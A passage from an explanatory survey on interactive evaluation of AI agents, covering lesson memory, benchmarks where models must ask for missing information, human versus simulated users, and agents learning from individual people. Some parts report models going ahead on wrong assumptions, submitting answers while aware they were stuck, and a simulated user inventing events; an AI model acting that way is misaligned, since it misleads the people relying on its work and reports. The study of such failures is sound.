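2. A small language model writes a lesson that states when it applies, what to do and what should happen as a result. For example, "When choosing from search results, check every condition first."
3. The system can use the lesson from its next action until the current attempt ends.
4. In later attempts, StepLearn hides the lesson from the model that chooses the actions. When that model takes an action of the relevant kind, a program records the lesson's prediction before the action and compares it with the result.
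5. StepLearn makes the lesson available again once at least two later attempts have supported it, and at least 67% of the attempts with a clear result have done so.

The attempt that produced a lesson doesn't count as evidence for it, and each later attempt counts only once. Three results for a lesson and one against are enough for it to be accepted, but two for and one against just miss the threshold. StepLearn keeps monitoring accepted lessons and can withdraw them.

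The success rates below are averages over five rounds, with every task repeated in each round. EvoTest, the strongest competing method in these experiments, revises the system's configuration between attempts. The feedback came from the test environments.

| Model and tasks | Nothing carried over | EvoTest | StepLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, websites | 46.5% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, household tasks | 21.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
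| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, websites | 25.0% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, household tasks | 66.4% | 83.9% | 88.1% |

Repeating the tasks mixes learning across items with retrying the same item, so the first round, when every task is new, is the more relevant test. GPT-5-mini completed 85.1% of the household tasks in that round. Lessons from earlier in the same attempt may have helped, but they can't explain most of the improvement, because the average over five rounds was still 81.8% when Zhao and colleagues withheld those lessons.

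Without the safeguards that remove or downgrade unhelpful lessons, GPT-5-mini's average on the household tasks fell from 84.0% to 76.4%. Most of the harm appeared late, with success dropping from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth, so a shorter test could have missed it.

It is less clear how much the test for new lessons contributes. Zhao and colleagues tried versions without learning at each step, without immediate use and without the safeguards, but no version removed only the test. On the websites, StepLearn also retrieves examples of successful attempts, which don't have to pass the test. Some of its gain there may come from these examples, as StreamBench's does.

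The test also checks a prediction, not whether the lesson is useful. The model can't see the lesson during this stage, so a correct prediction shows that a certain result tends to follow a certain kind of action, but not that reading the lesson would lead the model to act better. Zhao and colleagues leave that question to future work.

A tester could apply the same idea to a person's critiques in a paused evaluation. If the person writes "Always round up" after one item, the testing program could use the note when retrying that item but keep it out of later items until other answers supported it. This would delay the benefit of good advice but stop one careless remark from affecting the rest of the run.

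### What remains without the memory

The memory methods in this section don't change the model's weights, so deleting GPT-4o's saved diagnoses after a StreamBench run should lower its score on the same patients from about 92% back to about 71%.

Because the gain depends on saved text, people can also transfer it to other models by copying that text. In StreamBench's shared memory, a correct diagnosis from one model became an example for two others, without any training. A fair comparison therefore requires each model to start with its own empty memory.

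In their website experiments with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Zhao and colleagues also tested two methods that trained the model's weights. These reached 32.9% and 37.9%, well below StepLearn's 57.8%. Without its saved lessons and examples, though, StepLearn's model would fall back to about 25%, while the two trained versions would keep their smaller gains.

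## Experiments where the model can pause and ask

In the experiments described so far, the testing program controlled when feedback arrived. A test can also let the model choose when to pause and ask, which requires it to notice that something is missing. The reply usually helps only with the current item, but in one experiment below, researchers used such exchanges to train a model's weights.

In all of these runs, either a language model played the person or the item ended when the model being tested asked for help, so no real person replied to a model.

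### Tasks with pieces missing

The company Scale AI released *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in April 2026. Its 300 tasks come from two existing benchmarks, and half are about changing software and half about writing database queries. Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each task, of three kinds:

- Missing information (42% of gaps). A task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick they have to be.
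- Ambiguous requests (36%). A task asks about "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries those are.
- Contradictions (22%). A task asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

The annotators chose details that a model could neither look up nor easily guess. Many of the gaps become apparent only once the model starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had full access to the database and its documentation, compared with 11% when it had only the task description.

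The "ask_human" tool uses Llama 3.3 70B to decide which questions get one of the prepared replies. It rejects broad questions, and if a question covers two gaps, it answers only one of them. In a check against labels from human annotators, it recognised 91% of relevant questions, so a model being evaluated sometimes gets "irrelevant question" in reply to a good one.

### Scoring the questions

Ask-F1, the benchmark's measure of how well a model asks, combines two proportions:

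precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps closed / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has three gaps, and a model asks five questions. Two are relevant and close two of the gaps. Precision is 2/5, or 0.40, recall is 2/3, or about 0.67, and Ask-F1 is 0.50. Without the three irrelevant questions, Ask-F1 would be 0.80.

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a high score by asking about everything. A model that closed four of five gaps with 50 questions would have a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of only 14.5%.

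Ask-F1 doesn't measure whether the model completes the task. The model in the example would almost certainly fail with one of the three gaps still open, whether its score was 0.50 or 0.80.

### How much success depends on asking

The researchers gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as passed if at least one attempt succeeded. They compared runs where the model received all the missing information at the start with runs where it had to ask for it.

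| Model | Database tasks, told everything | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, told everything | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

For the two kinds of task combined, Scale's summary of the benchmark gives scores of 75 to 89% when the models had full information and 4 to 24% when they had to ask.

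The researchers built part of this difference into the test. They chose tasks that strong models could do with full information, and rejected any that models passed more than 5% of the time without asking. The all-or-nothing rule also means that a model can close most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. If a model has a 61% chance of closing each of four gaps, independently of the others, it closes all four in only about 14% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is then about 36%, which is close to Opus 4.6's actual result on the database tasks.

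Newer models did better, but the gains at the top were small. GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks and Opus 4.7 about 28%. The leaderboard gives a margin of about five points either way for the leading models and ranks Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as joint first, so small differences between them mean little. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is much larger than that margin. On the software tasks, the share of gaps closed rose from 27% to 55%, and the pass rate from 1% to 32%.

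### How the models failed

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and people checked samples of its labels. Different model families tended to fail in different ways.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked too few questions, between one and two per task, although the average task has nearly four gaps. They usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a database column for economic resilience, even though the column did not exist according to the documentation.

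Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than six questions per database task, but only 36% of them were relevant. Many were too broad to get a reply.

Scale reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, in which a model pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. That is nine of 20 failures, all on database tasks, in runs where Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20 (40%). The pattern may be real, but so few cases are weak evidence for it.

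### The same tasks in commercial coding tools

Scale's follow-up in May suggests that these habits depend on the coding tool as well as the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's tasks in the coding tools that customers use, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. One reason for the low pass rates was that some of the tools discourage or block questions once the model moves from planning to writing code.

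The researchers then added a custom tool for asking questions and instructions on when and how to use it. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded most strongly when told that it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording raised Claude Code only to 12%. Claude Code also improved when the instructions forbade it to treat patterns in the existing code as an answer.

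GPT-5.5's score rose from 7% to 53% without retraining, so a low score on these tasks can reflect the instructions as much as the model's ability. However, telling a model that it will fail unless it asks also reveals that something is missing. The same instruction could lead it to ask many pointless questions on a task with no gaps, which this benchmark doesn't test because every task has at least three. Even with the best instructions, all the tools scored well below what they achieved with full information.

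The way a model failed also changed with the tool. In the original testing program, GPT-5.5 asked its questions early, but in Codex it explored the files first. The original paper describes the failure patterns as properties of the models, a claim that now looks too strong.

### Training a model to ask

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on such exchanges to find out whether this would improve its questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes behaviour that earns a higher reward more likely. They trained separate versions for databases and software, with 120 training tasks and 30 held-out test tasks in each domain.

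The reward had two parts. Each question that hit a gap earned 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question cost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also earned the share of gaps it had asked about. In the earlier example with five questions and three gaps, the reward would be

2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 + 2/3 ≈ 0.97

A model that never asks gets a reward of 0. With three gaps, a question raises the reward on average if it has more than about a 14% chance of addressing a gap that is still open, so the reward favours asking even when the need for a question is quite uncertain.

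Training improved the model's questions on the held-out tasks. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench* that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that the model also completed more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

So exchanges from a test can change how a model behaves on later items, once someone uses them for training. Unlike the saved notes in the memory experiments, this change would survive if a tester wiped everything outside the weights. The model did not need to remember any of the replies, because the reward depended only on whether a question asked about missing information. Knowing what counts as a quick pit stop, for example, is no use on the next task.

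Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve on its own. The transfer between domains supports this, but a simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to ask several narrow questions every time. That could have worked in both domains because they used the same tool and the same strict judge, and every task had three to five gaps. Testing the model on complete tasks, where it should ask no questions, would help separate these explanations. So would using replies from real people, who may accept questions that Llama rejects.

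### When the person takes a larger part

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, varied how much the person takes part. Their scale runs from A1, where the model works alone, to A5, where the person directs the work throughout. They tested three of the five levels on 397 tasks in areas such as coding, research and customer service:

- At A1, the model gets no help.
- At A3, it can ask for information, feedback or permission, and the person replies.
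- At A4, the person also volunteers prepared information at a fixed point.

GPT-4.1 simulated the person and graded the results. The tested models were also fairly old when the study appeared in July 2026.

On average across five models, the pass rate was 8.4 percentage points higher at A3 than at A1. GPT-4.1 gained the most, at 16.9 points, perhaps partly because GPT-4.1 also wrote the replies. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, gained nothing, probably because it couldn't act on the replies.

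The researchers tested A4 only with GPT-4.1, on coding and research tasks.

| | A1 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks passed | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Person's share of the steps in coding | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| Research tasks passed | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Person's share of the steps in research | 0% | 7% | 14% |

On research tasks, going from A3 to A4 doubled the person's share of the steps and produced a net gain of one task out of 30, with eight tasks newly passing and seven newly failing. On coding tasks, 19 newly passed and six newly failed. Each task ran only once per level, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but the researchers traced the new failures to information that came too early or distracted the model. In an airline booking task that passed at both levels, A4 took 50% more turns than A3.

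The best time to involve the person depended on the kind of task. For tasks with unstated requirements, GPT-4.1 recovered 29% of its earlier failures when it could only ask for information, and 17% when it could only get feedback on its work. For tasks that needed repeated checking, it recovered 14% with questions and 31% with feedback. Allowing only one kind of pause therefore favours some tasks over others. Allowing every kind was usually no better than allowing only the most suitable one.

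### Knowing when to hand over

A model that can ask for help has to weigh the cost of interrupting someone against the risk of a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turned this into a rule. Let p be the model's chance of being right, c_ask the cost of the person's time and c_wrong the cost of a wrong action. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_wrong on average, so the model should hand over when that is more than c_ask, which means when

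p < 1 − c_ask / c_wrong

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. An overconfident model will ask too rarely even if it applies this rule correctly.

One experiment tested eight models on predictions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. The right answers came from records of real decisions. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. Nobody replied when a model handed over a case, so the experiment measures only the decision to pause.

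In the main runs, the models also read how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these accuracy figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model would hand over a case half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so the model would hand over most cases even if it was certain to be right. These runs did not state how serious a mistake would be, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But two models with equal accuracy could interrupt a person at very different rates.

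The models also misjudged their own accuracy. In 66% of the combinations of model and type of case, they acted as if they were more accurate than they were. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often each model handed over when it had no accuracy figure, so a model that rarely hands over for some other reason would also look overconfident.

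Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as handing over barely helped by itself. The share of its decisions that followed the rule rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. When the model could also reason at length before deciding, the share reached 78.8%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's share from 64.7% to 87.1%.

The researchers got still better results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy figure to calculate the expected cost and then made the decision. The model then followed the rule almost perfectly, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85%, and only 48 to 68% of its decisions were correct at the four-to-one cost ratio. It had learned to apply the rule to a number in the prompt, but in most paused evaluations it would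 have to estimate that number itself.

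## Studies in which real people give the answers

In almost every experiment so far, a program or a language model gave the feedback. The results apply to people only if this simulated user responds much as a person would. In 2023, researchers tested this by comparing single simulated comments with human ones. By 2026, two teams had replaced the simulated user with hundreds of people, and a third had let AI systems learn from individual people over 20 tasks.

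### Comments by people and by GPT-4

The 2023 comparison comes from MINT, a benchmark of 586 problems in reasoning, programming and simulated household tasks (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 simulated the user and commented on the tested model's work at each step. For GPT-3.5, these comments raised the success rate from about 36% to 51%. When GPT-4's feedback was only "good" or "bad", the rate rose by less than three percentage points.

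To test whether people's comments would have worked as well as GPT-4's, the researchers cut off each of 113 attempts at a random step. One of two people then wrote the next comment, and GPT-3.5 continued from there. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 32.7% of cases after a person's comment and in 33.6% after GPT-4's, a difference of one success. Two other people compared the comments and found GPT-4's more helpful in 54.9% of cases and the person's more helpful in 8.8%. They saw no difference in the rest.

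Each success rate has a standard error of more than four points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The result also doesn't hold for every model, since comments written by a version of GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 lowered the success rate by 10.4 points.

The two writers had no goal of their own and wrote one comment per attempt. A real user also decides what to mention, when to mention it and when to give up, and testing those choices requires a whole conversation.

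### People in the customer's role

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents, which are models that can act through software tools. A language model plays the customer and receives private instructions, such as to return an air purifier and ask for a refund through PayPal. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's policy and changes records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the expected one. Most of the customer's messages therefore help before the final result, by supplying a detail, confirming a change or objecting to one.

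In 2026, two teams replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the automatic scoring. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person worked through four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the 18, the researchers had run each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%). The agent therefore averaged 50% with the simulated customer, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States.

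The two averages are close only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it now managed 39.0%. To keep such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues averaged their sizes:

gap = Σ wᵢ × | hᵢ − sᵢ |, summed over the six levels of difficulty

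Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the American participants, the gap was 15.1 points.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably possible all along and would have looked easier in a second simulated run too. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, because the agent averaged 68% across all the retail tasks with this simulator, and a second run would more likely have raised the group's score than lowered it. But with three tasks at each level, one unusual task can change the result a lot.

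The simulated customer was also a better substitute for some people than for others. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap from the simulator was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because they recruited by race and dialect together, they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

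Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, covered more tasks with a newer agent. They had 451 people in the United States talk to GPT-5.2, with three conversations for each of 165 retail and airline tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The 63.6% figure has a standard error of about two points, so the 14-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

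By contrast, when the customer was played by one of four models that other teams had trained to imitate people, the agent did worse than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions. One of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

The two studies used different agents and tasks, so their success rates aren't comparable. Given the results of both, it is risky to treat a score obtained with one simulator as the score an agent would get with people. Changing the simulator can also change the score. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 67.0% of all the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

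### How the conversations differed

Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customers' messages. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggested a change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

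In the air-purifier task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The conversation with the human took eight turns, while the simulated one took three. Simulated customers often supply everything the agent needs at once, so the agent has to do much less to find out what a customer wants.

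The counts are rough because a program made them by matching words and patterns. For example, it could count "instead" as a change of approach even if nothing had gone wrong. Still, Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in politeness with other participants. Polite phrases appeared in 39.2% of their simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of real people's.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for about half of the simulated failures but only a quarter of the human ones, and the customer alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. Developers who rely on simulators might therefore focus on the agent's mistakes with tools and miss its trouble with misunderstandings. However, the human participants were acting out written instructions,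 which real customers don't have, so a participant could fail simply by forgetting a scripted request.

Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the customer role well and answered the survey carefully. These participants were probably more cooperative than an unfiltered group, so the true gap between people and simulators could be wider.

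Stronger models aren't reliably better at simulating customers. The researchers scored each simulator out of 100 for its resemblance to people, combining four measures of behaviour with the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of human participants with one another. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than the larger GPT-4o.

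Asking a model to act more like a person didn't solve the problem either. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to give information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of its messages with polite phrases fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with instructions to limit politeness, which narrowed the gap for some groups of users.

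### What people thought of the result

In a paused evaluation, a person may also have to decide whether the work is right. After each conversation, participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues said whether the agent had completed the task. They judged it successful in 70.6% of the cases the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the cases the program had marked as successes.

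Customers must have been wrong in some of these disagreements, since a person can leave satisfied even when the database contains a wrong entry. In others, the program may have rejected a valid solution because it differed from the expected one. Another team's audit had also found faults in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench. In either case, an agent given these customers' verdicts as feedback would often have been told the opposite of its official result.

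A language model's ratings weren't a good substitute for the survey. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points higher than people did. GPT-5.1 also gave higher ratings than people for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

### Simulated users that leak or invent information

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether a simulated user follows the benchmark's own instructions, which is a narrower question than whether it resembles a person. No people took part. Seven models played the user in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering phone support, airlines, retail and banking, and GPT-5.5 was always the agent.

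Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight requirements for each task, based on the simulated user's private instructions, and later judged the conversations against them. A simulated user passed a task only if it met every requirement, so with an average of 5.7 requirements per task, a model that met each one 95% of the time would pass only about 75% of tasks. Actual pass rates ranged from 59.9% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

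GPT-5.5's success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on who played the user. In 24.4% of the tasks it completed, the simulated user had broken at least one requirement. The most common fault was giving information too early. For example, one model began a phone-support conversation by giving a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. Another model, Gemma-26B, made up events. It wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and that a picture message had gone through when nothing in the simulated phone confirmed it.

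When a simulated user leaked information by giving it too early, the agent's success rate changed by an average of only four points, and in many comparisons it went up. But among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user had leaked something, so it got the same credit for less work. Such leaks matter most when a test is supposed to measure whether a model asks good questions. The "ask_human" tool in HiL-Bench avoids them because it gives only prepared replies.

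The figures for rule-breaking may be too low. In phone support, a program could check whether the simulated user had carried out the required actions, and it found an action missing in 54 of 658 conversations. Opus 4.8 had marked every requirement as met in 23 of those 54. Jain and Sandhu also ran each task only once per simulator, and one person checked a sample of the judgements.

### An agent that learns from one person

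The people in the τ-bench studies helped with one task at a time, and the agent kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Before agents became common, researchers had tried improving a system through successive rounds of human feedback. One example is *Continually improving extractive QA via human feedback* (Gao, Chen, Artzi and Choi, 2023), which deals with systems that answer questions by picking out a passage from a given text. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) cites it.

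Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, applied item-by-item human feedback to open-ended work. Their method, TAHI, updates an agent after every task it completes with a person. They recruited 30 people, who each did 20 tasks. Half were PhD students in computer science, who worked with the agent on abstracts for research papers. The rest had experience of data analysis in fields such as healthcare, business and engineering, and worked on charts.

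Each domain had three groups of five people. One group's agents learned by saving lessons to memory, and another's learned through updates to their weights. The third group's agents never changed, which gave the researchers recorded sessions for later experiments. In total, 20 of the 30 people worked with an agent that learned from them. Every agent started from the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B.

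A session went as follows:

1. The agent proposed a plan and a list of requirements, then produced a first version of the abstract or chart.
2. A language model checked the work against the requirements and displayed ticks and crosses, which the person could overrule.
3. The person could send messages, change the plan or the requirements, or edit the work directly, for example by dragging part of a chart to a new position.
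4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these actions into new or revised requirements, and the agent revised its work. The cycle continued until the person was satisfied.
5. In the two learning groups, the system updated that person's agent before the next task.

The agent's score for a task was the share of the final requirements that its first version met. When the agent wrote that version, it had received feedback on earlier tasks but none on the current one, as in prequential scoring.

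For the memory groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two kinds of notes after each session: facts and preferences, such as a liking for simple wording, and step-by-step procedures, such as how to build up an abstract. For the weights groups, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, a training method that works with pairs of answers, one better than the other. Here, the better answer was the final version from the session and the worse one was the agent's first version. For each pair, training reduces

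loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(final) / π₀(final) ) − log( π(first) / π₀(first) ) ] )

π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a version when it reads only the task, and π₀ is the probability before training on that session. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Before training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the final version becomes more likely relative to the first.

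The final version had taken several rounds of help, so Wang and colleagues merged its edits into a single pass and left out the person's actions. The model then learned to produce the improved work straight away instead of waiting for corrections.

### How much the agents improved

The table gives the average percentage of requirements met. The "no learning" columns show the original agent's scores on the same tasks. The fourth column shows the scores for the version that the person and the agent finished together.

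| Group | First version, no learning | First version, with learning | Final version, with the person's help | Held-out tasks, no learning | Held-out tasks, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, writing | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Memory, charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Weights, writing | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Weights, charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |

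Learning from earlier sessions raised the scores by 3.7 points in both writing groups, and by 9.9 and 12.1 points in the chart groups. This closed roughly half the gap between the original agent's first version and the version finished with the person's help. The averages include the first task, before the agent had learned anything, so they probably understate what it could do by the end.

The paper's abstract gives 20.9% as the largest improvement, which doesn't match these results. A rise from 69.0 to 81.1 is 17.5% of the starting score.

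The researchers then tested the agents on 30 held-out tasks in each domain, with no people involved and no further updates. The gains were between 2.2 and 5.0 points. The gains in writing were about as large as before, but those in charts were much smaller. Wang and colleagues suggest that the chart tasks varied more, so what the agents learned from 20 of them applied less to the next 30.

The groups that trained the agent's weights did at least as well as the groups that used memory, but different people worked with each method, so the table doesn't show which is better. Training the weights had the clear advantage that agents read fewer tokens (63% fewer in writing and 88% fewer in charts), because they didn't need a growing set of notes in their context.

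### Edits taught more than messages

Most of the feedback in earlier sections was text. In TAHI, people could also change the plan, the requirements and the work itself. To test whether this made a difference, the researchers built two memories from the third group's recorded sessions, one using everything each person did and the other using only the messages.

| What the memory contained | Writing | Charts |
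|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8 | 66.4 |
| Lessons from messages only | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| Lessons from all actions | 84.9 | 75.6 |

Messages alone added little, and most of the gain came from the other actions. A person may find it easier to move a label than to explain where it should go. An edit also shows the right answer, and both the theory and the experiments with worked examples suggest that showing the right answer works better than complaining about a wrong one.

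The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direct edits, because the full record also included people's changes to the requirements used to score the agents. If someone kept adding the same requirement, the memory could end up containing an item from the marking scheme. The full record also contained more feedback, so the result doesn't show that an edit is more useful than a message of the same length.

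### What the agents failed to learn

The researchers compared the adapted agent's first version with the one the person helped to finish, looking at requirements the original agent had missed. On writing tasks, the agents learned 70 to 74% of what people taught them about surface form and terminology, such as word limits and how to introduce an abbreviation, but only 42 to 43% of what people taught them about how to frame the problem and how much specific detail to include.

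For charts, they met 94% of the requirements about the HTML file and 75% of those about showing the data accurately. They did much worse on colour and emphasis, where the two methods failed to learn 60% and 50% of people's expertise. A note about which bar to highlight in one chart may not help with the next, because the choice depends on what each chart is meant to show, whereas a rule such as "use one paragraph" applies to every abstract.

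The agents also learned personal requirements more readily than shared ones. Wang and colleagues called a requirement "shared" if more than 60% of the other people's lists for the same task covered it. About 70% of requirements were shared. In writing, memory raised the score by 0.3 points on shared requirements and by 6.2 points on personal ones. For charts, the gains were 6.1 and 19.6 points. Training the weights produced the same pattern.

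An agent that serves one person is supposed to learn that person's preferences, but doing so is weaker evidence that it became a better writer in general. When the researchers merged the lessons from several people into one agent, its writing score fell with two of the three methods and rose by one point with the third. The merged chart agents improved by 1.1 to 3.3 points.

### Testing the design of TAHI

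The person who taught an agent also shaped the requirements it had to meet. This makes sense if the goal is to satisfy that person, but the score can't show whether anyone else would prefer the result. In the memory groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the notes and turned people's actions into requirements. If it described the same preference in similar words in both, the agent would have had something close to the marking scheme in its context.

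The held-out tasks have the same problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote their requirements, using each person's general guidelines and the requirements that had recurred in that person's sessions. The gains on these tasks show that the lessons transferred to new tasks, but they don't show whether a different judge would also find an improvement. A language model also graded the work against the requirements, and nobody compared the old and new agents' work blind.

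The adapted agents' true gain could be larger than the table shows. On the 20 main tasks, people revised the requirements while looking at the adapted agent's first version, so the final list was likely to include that version's faults. The original agent did the same tasks separately, so the list may have missed some of its faults.

People's involvement made the requirements harder to satisfy. First versions scored 98.3% in writing and 88.7% in charts against lists that a language model wrote from the instructions alone, but 82.3% and 66.4% against lists that grew out of the sessions. The finished versions still scored highly, which suggests that the extra requirements caught real faults and weren't impossible to meet. For writing, the session lists caught a similar share of faults to lists written by people alone, despite the advantage claimed in the abstract. For charts, the session lists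 caught more, but the people had written one general list for all the tasks, while each session list was specific to its task.

The small number of people is a more serious limit. The researchers report that every gain is statistically significant, based on 100 pairs of scores per group, from five people with 20 tasks each. But the scores from one person aren't independent, because they share an agent, a set of lessons and one person's taste, so each group is closer to five observations than to 100. Even if all five agents in a group had improved, chance alone would move all five in the same direction one time in 16.

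The original agent's score depended on which people set the requirements. On the same 20 chart tasks, it scored 77.0 under one group's requirements, 69.0 under another's and 66.4 under the third's, a spread about as large as the gains from learning. More reassuringly, scores improved for all four groups, on both the main tasks and the held-out ones.

TAHI includes a run without feedback, but no runs with the uninformative or shuffled feedback described in the section on measurement, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on what each person taught. Giving each agent the notes from someone else's sessions would have been an easy test. If those notes had helped just as much, it would mean the agents had learned mainly how to do the task, and if they had helped much less, it would mean the agents had learned mainly what one person wanted.

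## Deployed systems: what happens to the answers afterwards

In TAHI, the researchers deliberately trained the agents' weights and knew which session went into which update. When someone tests a commercial model, the provider decides whether to train on the conversation, and the tester doesn't see any training that follows. A correction typed during a test can therefore be used to train a model without the tester intending it.

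### From a typed reply to a weight update

In the three-item run, the person corrected the model's parking charge from £15.83 to £20. Four things have to happen before a reply like this can change a commercial model's weights:

1. The provider's servers receive the conversation and keep a log of it.
2. The provider selects the conversation for training.
3. A person or a program turns it into a training example. They might label £15.83 as a bad answer, pair it with £20 as the worse and better answers, or write a full solution for the model to imitate.
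4. The provider trains a later model on the example.

That later model may then answer £20 even with an empty memory, in which case the item is no longer a valid test of that model, whoever runs it. The person's own words may have been lost at step 3, because the training example might contain only the question and the right answer.

A tester can block this path at different points.

| Arrangement | Where the path stops | What the tester depends on |
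|---|---|---|
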